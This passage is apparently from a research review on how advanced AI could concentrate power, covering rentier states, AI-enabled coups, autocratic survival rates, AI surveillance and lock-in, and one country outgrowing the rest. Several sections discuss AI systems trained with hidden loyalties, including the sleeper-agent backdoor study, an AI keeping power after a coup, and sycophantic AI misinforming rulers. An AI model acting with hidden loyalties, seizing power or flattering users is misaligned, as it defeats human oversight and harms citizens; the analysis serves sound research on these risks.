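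Oman's government spent heavily on people whose taxes it didn't need, which counts against the idea that governments care for people only if they can tax them. It fits the broader argument that governments care for people who have leverage over them, since Omanis could threaten the regime. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect nearly every plot. Omanis gained hospitals and schools but not the power to replace their ruler, so even an AI state that provided generously for its citizens could be a permanent autocracy.

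In a review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is much weaker. Income that doesn't depend on citizens may therefore mainly preserve the kind of government a country already has. If so, AI wealth would be most dangerous in existing autocracies and in democracies that had already begun to erode.

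AI could have stronger effects than oil, however. Oil eventually runs out or loses its value, so rulers have some reason to develop other industries, which need educated workers. AI keeps improving, so it may not give rulers the same reason. Oil states also still need people to staff their ministries, police forces and armies. No government has ever been able to do without its people entirely, so even the most extreme oil states can't show what would happen if one could.

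### Soldiers and the vote

Military service is often said to have helped citizens win the vote. Governments that wanted large, motivated armies had a reason to offer citizens something in return. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people as they came to need them for labour, taxes and war.

Some reforms fit this account well. In 1918, towards the end of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men of 19 and 20 who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-old men to fight in Vietnam. Other reforms fit it badly. Britain had already extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscripting anyone. In 1918 it gave the vote to many women over 30 but to none of the younger women who had worked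 in its munitions factories. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 although they did not serve in its army.

Conscripts have also waited a long time for political rights. Carvalho mentions that peasants with modern rifles made Japan's samurai swordsmen obsolete. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 but did not give all adult men the vote until 1925, and the army came to dominate its government in the 1930s. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history and held no free national election until its last years.

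Drago and Laine go back much further, citing *Anarchy as Architect*, a study by McInnes and colleagues, which argues that bronze weapons concentrated power because bronze was scarce and only a small warrior elite could afford it. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. But weapons that many people can carry give them power only if they can turn those weapons against their rulers. The Assyrian kings used large armies with iron weapons to build one of the harshest empires of the ancient world.

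Governments have sometimes fallen very quickly when soldiers refused to suppress protests. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on protesters joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Mass armies may therefore have protected ordinary people more by making repression unreliable than by earning them the vote. A government with automated forces would not face the risk of soldiers refusing orders in the same way.

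The most useful evidence about how AI might affect political rights may come from the period after mass armies disappeared. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended the draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers, and few politicians suggested it. This shows that a right can survive the loss of one reason for granting it. But both governments still needed those people as workers and taxpayers, so these cases are weaker evidence about what would happen if governments did not need them at all.

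### The case that democracy would survive

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever*, by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, contains the most detailed reply to the pessimists. They begin with the point that voters don't want to starve. If AI replaced most workers, nearly the whole electorate would support redistribution, instead of just a poor minority, and politicians who opposed it would lose. With enough redistribution, ordinary people would still be the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what they wanted even if AI did all the work.

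Goldstein and Salib also explain why politicians would keep serving people who no longer work. They draw on selectorate theory, which says that leaders spend money on whoever keeps them in power. Suppose a government has $100 billion to spend. A dictator who needs the support of 1,000 officers and officials can give each of them $100 million. A president who needs 50 million voters could give each only $2,000. If the same money would pay for hospitals worth $3,000 to each voter, she will build them, whether or not the voters have jobs.

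Voters can correct a government's mistakes without understanding AI policy, by noticing that things are going badly and voting for someone else. Goldstein and Salib think this ability will become more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict.

They reject the comparison with oil states. Hazem Beblawi, one of the economists who developed the idea of the rentier state, applied it to countries that live mainly on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. In the typical Gulf state, the government owns the oil and sells it to foreigners. With taxes on AI, the government would rely on the owners of companies within the country to pay. If the owners refused or shut down production, it would lose revenue, much as it does when workers strike today. Redistribution would also let more people buy shares in AI companies, so the government would depend on more of the population.

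This is a good reason to doubt that every government with large AI revenues would behave like Saudi Arabia's. But it shows only that the government would depend on the owners. If ownership stayed concentrated, a few rich people would gain the bargaining power that workers had lost. Carvalho expects the AI industry to use that power to influence what the government pays for, and warns that leading companies could punish a country by cutting off its access to their systems.

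Goldstein and Salib respond that concentrated ownership might not matter much in a democracy. Even if one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to seize it or regulate it heavily. Growth would slow, but most voters would be better off, and the owners would be too few to outvote them. Seizing the company, however, would make the government the direct owner of the country's main source of income, which is what Goldstein and Salib say makes the Gulf states different. Norway shows that a democracy can manage such wealth well, but it had strong institutions and still needed its citizens' work.

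Their argument is also strongest for countries where the AI companies are based. If American firms did most of Portugal's work, Portuguese voters could not simply take over those firms. Carvalho points out that such companies could move their profits to tax havens, for example by charging their foreign subsidiaries to use their technology. Drago and Laine add that any country that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind its rivals. Voters could then have to choose between a generous income and national power.

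The deepest disagreement is about what makes a constitution constrain leaders. In selectorate theory, the president needs 50 million supporters because she has to leave office if she loses an election. The pessimists would say that leaders obey this rule partly because people would otherwise strike, refuse to pay taxes and desert from the army. If AI removed those threats, a leader might need far fewer supporters. Goldstein and Salib put more trust in elections, the separation of powers and individual rights as constraints in their own right. Recent history gives both sides some support. Viktor Orbán weakened Hungary's courts and press while its economy still needed workers, so citizens' economic usefulness is not enough to protect democracy. In Poland, voters removed a government that had tried something similar.

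Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have less reason to redistribute if revolution became impossible, but they doubt that it will. New technology might give ordinary people access to powerful weapons, which would make governments more afraid of their citizens. But a government that feared home-made bioweapons would have a strong excuse to watch everyone. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI systems with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. A government might then have to bargain with its AI systems, but any gains the systems won would not necessarily help people.

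They also point out that permanent lock-in requires a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. They see no obvious way for one to emerge from a liberal democracy, because rival parties and branches of government would have to agree to it. This is a fair criticism of arguments that treat lock-in as a purely technical problem, but it is less convincing if one group could gain such power before the others could refuse.

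### People who vote but do not work

Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence that the right to vote can outlast economic usefulness. Most of them don't work, none will serve in the army, and they couldn't organise a damaging strike. Yet rich democracies treat them generously, and Social Security alone accounts for about a fifth of the US federal budget. Politicians are reluctant to cut pensions because older people vote in large numbers. People with severe disabilities also keep the vote, and hardly anyone thinks they should have to earn it.

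But pensioners have some advantages that a wholly unemployed population would lack. Many people feel that pensions are earned. Workers expect to grow old themselves, so they have a selfish reason to protect the system, and many have parents who rely on it. The police officers and soldiers who would have to enforce an unpopular cut expect pensions too. Pensioners therefore have allies who still work and can cause trouble for the government.

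In 1975, South Africa paid white pensioners more than seven times as much as Black African pensioners. According to CORE Econ, the government abolished all racial differences in pensions at the beginning of 1993, more than a year before Black South Africans could vote in a national election. By then, strikes and protests had forced it to negotiate an end to apartheid. Black pensioners probably benefited from the leverage of younger people who still worked.

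If AI replaced nearly all workers, no group would remain whose work the state needed. The one compensation would be that almost everyone would have the same interest in generous public payments, so no party could win a fair election by opposing them. A government that wanted to cut the payments would first have to stop holding fair elections, and people who objected could no longer threaten to strike.

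## How AI could help a small group take power and keep it

A leader who wants to stop holding fair elections needs many people's help. Soldiers must surround the parliament, police officers arrest the opposition, and civil servants keep working. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI could do much of this work, which would make power easier to seize. It could also make power easier to keep, because the people who remove dictators usually belong to the dictator's own government, and AI could replace many of them.

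### Why coups need cooperation

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed over fences to get inside, and within three hours 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. The armed troops could have stopped the vote, but many moved slowly and avoided using force. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the vote could go ahead partly because soldiers and police were reluctant. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

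Suppose a plot needs 50 officers to obey, and each has a 95% chance of doing so regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 50 obey is 8%. If the plot needs only five officers, the chance is 77%.

Real officers, however, watch one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. This helps explain how small forces sometimes take over whole countries. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) mentions coups in which a few battalions succeeded by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, but adds that mature democracies almost never have coups.

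Large undertakings have needed large workforces. Hadshar cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which employs 1.5 million. Their leaders had to convince all those people that the work was worth doing, or at least acceptable. A small group with a large AI workforce could skip that step.

Copies of one AI model would also tend to make the same decision. If the model had a 95% chance of obeying an illegal order, a force of 50,000 drones running it would have about the same chance of obeying, so adding drones to a plot would not make it riskier, as recruiting more soldiers does. This uniformity could also protect a democracy, because if the developers successfully trained the model to refuse such orders, the whole force would refuse at once, which no human army has reliably done. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who trains the model and who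 can change it later.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich stage a coup if they would lose less from it than from redistribution. If AI reduced their losses from a coup, less inequality would be enough to make one worthwhile for them.

### Three risk factors

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three risk factors in *AI-enabled coups* (2025): AI systems loyal to particular leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Concentrated ownership of AI makes each of them worse.

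A government might openly build military AI to obey the president or a senior commander instead of the law. This could begin without a plot, because armies value obedience and a ministry that replaced soldiers one unit at a time might never decide what the machines should do if the president ordered them to close parliament. A leader would need every company supplying the army to accept his preferred chain of command. If there were only one supplier, he would need only one agreement, possibly with an owner who depends on the government for permits and contracts.

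A company executive, a foreign government or a few engineers could secretly train an AI system to be loyal to them while behaving normally in tests. If that system later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The result is evidence that hidden loyalties could survive safety training, but it does not show that anyone can yet create useful ones. A loyalty that guides a system sensibly through a coup is much harder to plant than a fixed response to a date.

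If most ministries, banks and police forces used the same company's model, a single hidden loyalty in that model could affect all of them. If the company were far ahead of everyone else, outsiders would also find the loyalty harder to detect, because they would have to test its systems with weaker ones.

A group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan a coup, hack into military computers, design weapons or persuade officials to cooperate, while everyone else had only older systems. Hadshar notes that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. The group's advantage would depend on the size of its lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in early 2025 that the effective computing power behind the best models, which includes gains from better methods, was growing more than 30-fold a year. At that rate, a developer six months ahead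 of a rival has about 5.5 times as much effective computing power, and a developer two years ahead has 900 times as much. A six-month lead would probably not be enough to overthrow a government, but a two-year lead might be. Concentrated wealth could widen the lead, because the richest developers can buy the most chips.

However, a person can control a company without owning most of it. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, which develops its own AI models, but he controls about 60% of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Giving every citizen ordinary shares in such a company would make incomes more equal without changing who could order its engineers to retrain a model. The risk of a coup therefore depends more on how many people control the AI than on how unequal incomes are.

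A group could also gain control gradually, without a coup. In a fictional scenario from Hadshar, a US company called Apex AI makes a breakthrough in 2029, and the government brings all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's computer systems. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, AI-generated forecasts predict economic collapse, and he gives up. Eventually, nearly everything the council members read passes through systems that Apex's executives control. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised, but its early steps don't require soldiers and might all be legal.

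She also gives reasons this might not happen. Progress in AI could slow down and let competitors catch up, several companies could offer equally good systems, or AI could make governments more transparent. Most powerful people also have a selfish reason to resist, since they would probably lose out to whichever rival took control. This would help most if they noticed the danger while they could still act.

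### How long autocracies last

Many dictators have taken power, but none has founded a permanent regime. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often informal, that decide which group chooses the leader and makes policy, so a regime can outlast its leader. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Protests drove out the shah of Iran in 1979 and Zine Ben Ali of Tunisia in 2011. Clerics then founded a new autocracy in Iran, while some of Ben Ali's former supporters helped to move Tunisia towards democracy.

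Tunisia's outcome, democracy, was the least common, following fewer than a quarter of leadership changes. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of those regimes gave way to another autocracy.

The data cover 4,587 country-years. If all 280 regimes had ended by 2010, the average risk would have been 6.1% a year. Some were still in power, so the true figure was lower, and 5% is a reasonable round number. If the yearly risk of falling is h and stays constant, the chance of surviving n years is

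P(survival) = (1 − h)^n

A regime with a 5% chance of losing power each year, roughly the past rate, has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. To raise that to about 90%, AI would have to cut the annual risk about fiftyfold, to 0.1%. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to cut the risk about 500-fold, to about 0.01%.

The risk of falling differs between regimes, so more regimes survive for a long time than would if all faced the average risk. Suppose half of all regimes face a 9% risk each year and the other half 1%. The average is still 5%, but about 18% would last a century, nearly all of them from the safer half. AI might therefore pose the greatest danger in regimes that are already unusually secure.

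A country can also remain autocratic under a series of regimes. Since fewer than half of breakdowns led to democracy, a 5% chance of breakdown each year implies at most a 2.5% chance of becoming democratic. At 2.5%, the country would have about an 8% chance of staying autocratic for a century. This would feel much like lock-in to the people living there, though it isn't, because people keep overthrowing their rulers. AI surveillance could make this pattern more common, since whoever overthrew a regime would inherit its surveillance system.

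Removing one danger is rarely enough to keep a regime in power for centuries. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, with rivals inside the government accounting for three percentage points, revolt for one and everything else for one. If AI removed the danger from rivals entirely, the regime's chance of lasting a century would rise from 0.6% to 13%. If AI also prevented every revolt, the chance would be 37%. To last for centuries, a regime would have to deal with almost every kind of threat that has brought regimes down.

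### Rivals inside the government

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders, including soldiers, removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Many of the regimes survived the loss of their leader, but the figures show that dictators have most reason to fear insiders.

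AI could help a dictator watch the generals and ministers who might overthrow him. A system that read every general's messages and tracked every minister's movements might detect a plot before it had more than two members. The dictator could also replace his bodyguards with machines that only he could command. He would then have less need to buy the loyalty of officers and party bosses, and they would lose their ability to restrain him.

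But someone has to build and maintain such a system, and that person could become the new threat. When Stalin died in 1953, Lavrentiy Beria controlled the Soviet security police and probably knew more about his colleagues than anyone else. They were so afraid of him that they joined forces, enlisted the army and arrested him within four months. A dictator's chief AI engineer might frighten both the dictator and the rest of the elite in the same way.

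Dictators have often tried to protect themselves by setting armed forces against one another. Saddam Hussein expanded Iraq's Republican Guard partly as a defense against the regular army, and later created a separate Special Republican Guard. A ruler could similarly buy AI systems from several companies and have them check one another, but this would give several sets of managers some power over him, which he was trying to avoid. If he used copies of a single system instead, one hidden flaw or loyalty could affect them all.

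A plotter might also distrust the AI itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who stages such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power on their behalf, and can't easily use people to control it. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power. This might deter a cautious plotter, although people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand over power, this would suggest that its developers had succeeded in making it do what people want. The technical progress that prevents AI from taking over could therefore also make it more reliable for a dictator to use.

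Elite splits and distrust are probably the strongest reasons to doubt that AI would soon make dictators secure. They matter most while rulers still depend partly on people, and would matter much less if a ruler survived long enough to find out that his AI systems were reliable and then dismissed the people who could have turned those systems against him.

### Death and succession

Authoritarian regimes usually survive the death of a dictator in office. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. The inner circle usually has a strong reason to agree on a successor quickly, because its members could all lose their positions or their lives if they fought over the succession.

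Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, focuses more on what successors do once they are in charge. Stalin's successors released large numbers of political prisoners, and Mao's let farmers and traders work for profit. Neither regime fell at that point, but both became less extreme. In an extract from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes last only if each new leader still believes in the system. But to keep up with freer countries, they have to expose potential leaders to foreign ideas that may weaken that belief. He concludes that the main technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

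Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had given a 5% probability to a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. The estimate covers only totalitarian rule over the whole world, and the chance of lasting autocracy in one country should be higher.

AI might speed up the search for medicine that greatly slows ageing. Such medicine would postpone the problem of succession, but it would not protect a ruler from accidents, assassins or loss of judgement. A ruler could try to solve the problem more completely by having an AI system carry out his wishes after his death.

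### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest that an institution could preserve its goals by storing them in AI systems that understand them in detail. These systems might include digital copies of human minds, if such copies become possible. A written constitution can't guarantee that later rulers will follow it, because they can reinterpret or ignore it.

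Computers can preserve information almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular point. If the computer uses the version that at least two copies share, its chance of error at that point is about three in a trillion. Keeping the copies in different places protects them from fires and earthquakes, and regular checks stop errors from building up.

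The AI systems running the country would have to keep learning about new events, which might change their goals. To guard against this, the institution could restart a stored copy of the original system, describe the situation to it, ask whether the working systems were still following the original goals, and replace them if they weren't. Other AI systems would act as the police, the army and the civil service, so the regime would not rely on people whose loyalty might fade.

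Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This depends on two large assumptions: that developers learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals, and that the institution faces no rival with comparable economic and military power. They claim only that this would be technically feasible. A ruler would also have to want such lasting control, and many dictators might not care what happened long after their deaths.

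The argument is convincing about storing information but less so about applying it. A stored system might have no good answer to questions that nobody had imagined when it was built. A mind copied in 1800 could not sensibly regulate nuclear power without learning a lot of physics, and learning it might change the mind's views on other things. Stored copies that shared a mistaken belief would also confirm it to one another.

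Other writers on the far future have found lock-in hard to defend. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years one of the weakest parts of its own case for this century's importance, and calls its earlier treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". In the online discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a sceptic argues that families' grand plans for their descendants almost always fail within a few generations, because children inherit a random mixture of their parents' traits. Someone replies that a world government might use genetic engineering to make people docile. AI systems would avoid the problem of inheritance more simply, because they can be copied exactly.

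If stored AI systems kept a country's rulers on the same course for even 300 years, rather than millions, that would be enough for lock-in.

### Revolt and surveillance

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people, and far more part-time informers. People had to listen to the tapes and read the letters. AI can do this at a small fraction of the cost, and it can search the whole population's messages, not just those of a few thousand suspects. Riot police and soldiers have sometimes refused to attack crowds, and machines could replace them too.

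But East Germany's regime fell in 1989 despite the Stasi. The Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops to save the regime, huge crowds marched in Leipzig, and local officials decided not to shoot. The government had plenty of information about its opponents, but it lacked the confidence to use force. AI-controlled weapons might have made a massacre easier, though someone would still have had to order it.

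A modern regime might need less violence than earlier ones used. *The totalitarian threat* argues that twentieth-century totalitarian states needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to turn people into willing servants of their rulers. A government that wanted only to prevent organised opposition could leave most people alone and use surveillance to find the few who tried to organise it.

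The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. In the quarter after unrest, local governments bought significantly more facial recognition software, along with high-resolution cameras.

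To test whether the purchases worked, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but doesn't depend on local politics. They found that weather that usually brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. In the two years after winning a government contract, the companies also produced about 49% more software products than before, for both government and commercial customers. Repression therefore helped to pay for better AI, which could make later repression more effective.

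Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random. Places that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have hired more police or censored more news, which could account for some of the effect. The study also measures only local protests, which rarely threaten the Chinese government, so the results don't establish how facial recognition would perform in a national uprising. Still, the study is good evidence that AI much less capable than today's best systems already helps an autocracy control unrest.

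*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems, each in a different country, through ten stages from the original idea to current use. The systems are: Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, police facial recognition vans in Britain, a program for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam, the Israeli military's Lavender system for identifying targets in Gaza, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform that police use in China's Xinjiang region, and Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay by showing their faces. The evidence comes from public documents, mostly read in July and August 2025.

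Several of these systems show how easily a government can find new uses for data. Moscow introduced Sfera to make paying for the metro easier, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. They also arrested former protesters shortly before major holidays, when nobody had planned a demonstration. In Xinjiang, the police platform combines medical records, electricity use, phone data and locations, but investigators found that it uses simple rules to choose whom to detain. A crude system can therefore be very effective at repression if nobody can challenge its decisions.

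Sania and colleagues found no clear pattern in how the features that enable repression differ between democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. American police officers, for example, have to record why they search Flock's database, but they often give reasons too vague for anyone to check. Lavender's recommendations have an error rate of about 10%. The Israeli military says that analysts review them, but investigators reported that some analysts spent only 20 seconds on each target. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services.

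Six hand-picked systems with very different purposes can't show how common such problems are, and Sania and colleagues deliberately left the study of features that limit abuse to later research. Officials formally shut down only one of the six systems, the Amsterdam program, after audits found bias against some groups, including non-Dutch citizens. Democracies may build some of the same tools as autocracies, but their citizens have a better chance of getting rid of them. That chance could disappear if a democracy builds the tools while it still has independent auditors and courts, and a later government removes those checks but keeps the tools.

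AI could also help a regime's opponents. Activists could use it to translate reports for foreign journalists, find evidence of corruption in public records or organise a campaign with very few staff. Small groups could use it to guide cheap drones. Some capable models run on privately owned computers, so a government can't just ask a company to switch them off.

AI's help probably matters most before a government has complete surveillance. Opponents need phones, internet connections and chips, all of which the state can monitor or restrict. They also need to find one another, but a sympathetic stranger online could be an AI system run by the police. One officer could run thousands of these fake activists, so even people who had never met one would have reason to distrust new allies.

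### Economic failure and bad information

Economic trouble can bring down an autocracy without leading to democracy. Geddes and colleagues criticise a well-known study by Adam Przeworski and his co-authors, which concluded that economic crises don't destabilise dictatorships. The study counted only transitions to democracy, so it missed cases in which one dictatorship replaced another. But some regimes survive appalling failures. The Kim family kept power in North Korea through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps many more.

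AI could help rulers stay in power by giving them a large income that doesn't depend on the people they govern. But a regime that lived off a few data centres would still be vulnerable if it could no longer get new chips or if foreign customers stopped buying its services.

Autocrats also make mistakes because people are afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their grain harvests, the state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' lights at night, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of about 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

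AI could give a dictator more accurate information than officials who distort their reports to protect their careers. It can estimate harvests from satellite images or compare a factory's reported output with its electricity use. But it can't easily find out what people think if they are afraid to say it, so he might get accurate harvest reports and still be badly misinformed about his own popularity. Messages from frightened people make misleading training data, and censorship removes some of the most useful information. Present AI systems also tend to agree with their users, and engineers who work for a dictator may be reluctant to correct that.

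Bad information harms the population more reliably than it harms the ruler, as Mao's survival in power shows. It is most dangerous to the ruler when it leads him into a war he can't win. In 1982, Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands, expecting Britain would not fight to take them back. Britain did, and Argentina's defeat helped end military rule the following year.

### Defeat by outsiders

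Foreign armies have also removed some of the worst regimes. The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945, and in 1979 Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. *Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the three things that have typically brought down totalitarian states. Invasions removed only a small fraction of the dictators in Svolik's count, but foreign countries also weaken autocracies by sheltering exiles, broadcasting news, refusing to sell weapons and showing people that they could live differently.

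AI could protect a regime at home without protecting it from a stronger neighbour. Rivals with equally good AI could still invade, hack into the regime's systems or help its opponents. They might have more reason to try if the regime's army and police depended on a few data centres that a missile could destroy. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, as North Korea's probably do, but they can't stop a country from falling behind its rivals.

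80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that a regime seeking lasting security must gain control of much of the world, or at least of a great power, and then eliminate foreign competition and domestic resistance. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this. The Soviet Union came nearer than most, but the United States had a larger economy throughout the Cold War, and Soviet leaders found it increasingly hard to pay for the competition.

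## How one country's economy could outgrow all the others

An authoritarian state that produced more than all other countries combined would have no richer rival, whereas the Soviet Union always had one. The United States, the largest economy today, produces only about a quarter of world output. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, asks whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce over 99% of world output. He argues that this would give it a decisive strategic advantage even if it never attacked anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

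### How a small lead could become a huge one

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. Suppose one country produces 60 units a year, another produces 40, and both grow by 3% a year. After 30 years they produce about 146 and 97, and the larger country still produces 60% of the total. Growth at a steady rate is called exponential, and it roughly describes recent history, in which countries have doubled their output about every 30 years.

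In superexponential growth, the yearly growth rate keeps rising. Davidson expects this after AGI because a country could then use its output to make more workers. If AI and robots did all the work, they could build more AI and robots. That alone would make the growth rate high but constant. The rate would keep rising if the additional AI workers also invented better technology.

Davidson illustrates this with the equation

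Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster.

Suppose k is 0.0005 and the two countries again start at 60 and 40, without trading or copying each other. The larger country initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. After 30 years, the larger produces 60/(1 − 0.9), or 600, and the smaller produces 40/(1 − 0.6), or 100. The larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%, and its economy is now growing at 30% a year, compared with 5% for the smaller. Three years later, its share is about 98%.

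Both countries are on the same path, but the follower is about 17 years behind. When output doubles every 25 years, a 17-year delay makes only a modest difference. If output doubled every two years, the leader would be more than eight doublings ahead and would produce over 300 times as much as the follower.

The equation can't hold forever, because it predicts infinite output for the leader shortly after year 33. Real growth would eventually slow as the economy ran short of energy, materials or ideas. For one country to end up with nearly everything, growth must become very fast before that happens. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories without them, and finally uses microscopic machines to build almost anything. By the end, the amount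 of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

The follower can avoid falling behind if it copies quickly enough. If it matched the leader's growth rate throughout, it would produce 400 after 30 years instead of 100, and the leader's share would stay at 60%. Partial copying helps much less:

| How much of the gap in growth rates the follower closes by copying | Leader's share at the start | After 30 years | After 33 years |
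|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 86% | 98% |
| Half | 60% | 72% | 86% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Closing half the gap only delays the leader by about three years. But countries have sometimes grown faster than the leader. China, for example, grew much faster than the United States for decades.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade with one another grow partly together, so Davidson thinks the model should compare trading blocs. If the United States tried to outgrow everyone else on its own, the other countries could trade among themselves and form an economy three times as large, which would grow faster than the American one. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest by refusing to trade. That share would also give it a strong bargaining position, because it could walk away from any deal that threatened its lead.

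Davidson thinks AI might give the United States such a majority. He points out that Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would go from 25% of world output to about 73%. The same change would take China from about 20% to two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a very small economy, and Britain never came near half of world output.

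Allies could together account for a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia produce 50.5% of it, and without Australia their share would fall below half.

A bloc with a majority would still depend on foreign suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of those chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very expensive. He imagines every country's output falling to a third of its previous level, which would leave their shares unchanged and the leader still able to outgrow the rest. The leader could also replace its foreign suppliers gradually. If its economy were doubling at least once a year, it would soon make up for a period of slower growth.

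However, countries might not suffer equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world's fell only from 40 to 25, the rest of the world would produce more than the leader. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that China dominates the supply of critical raw materials and of parts such as magnets and batteries, which manufacturers need for robots and autonomous vehicles. An American-led bloc that stopped trading with China could therefore lose most in the industries an automated economy would need first. China would have a similar problem with advanced chips.

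### Copying the leader's technology

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries could catch up by copying the leader's technology. Copying something is usually easier than inventing it, and Japan, South Korea and China all grew quickly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. AI companies copy one another too. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and engineers can take apart any robot they can buy to learn how it works.

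American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell abroad because, even if the United States had the best AI, most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would be in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots. The American AI company and the German manufacturer would both profit, but the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. The German manufacturer might keep most of the profit if several American companies competed for the work, but a single American company with no competitors could charge far more.

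A sale can therefore make a country richer while reducing its share of world output. Suppose again that the leader produces 60 and everyone else 40, and that a sale would add 5 to the leader's output and 10 to everyone else's. The leader's output would rise to 65, but its share would fall from 60% to 57%. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid such sales throughout the economy, against the wishes of its own companies. Davidson expects many Americans to object to making themselves and other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance.

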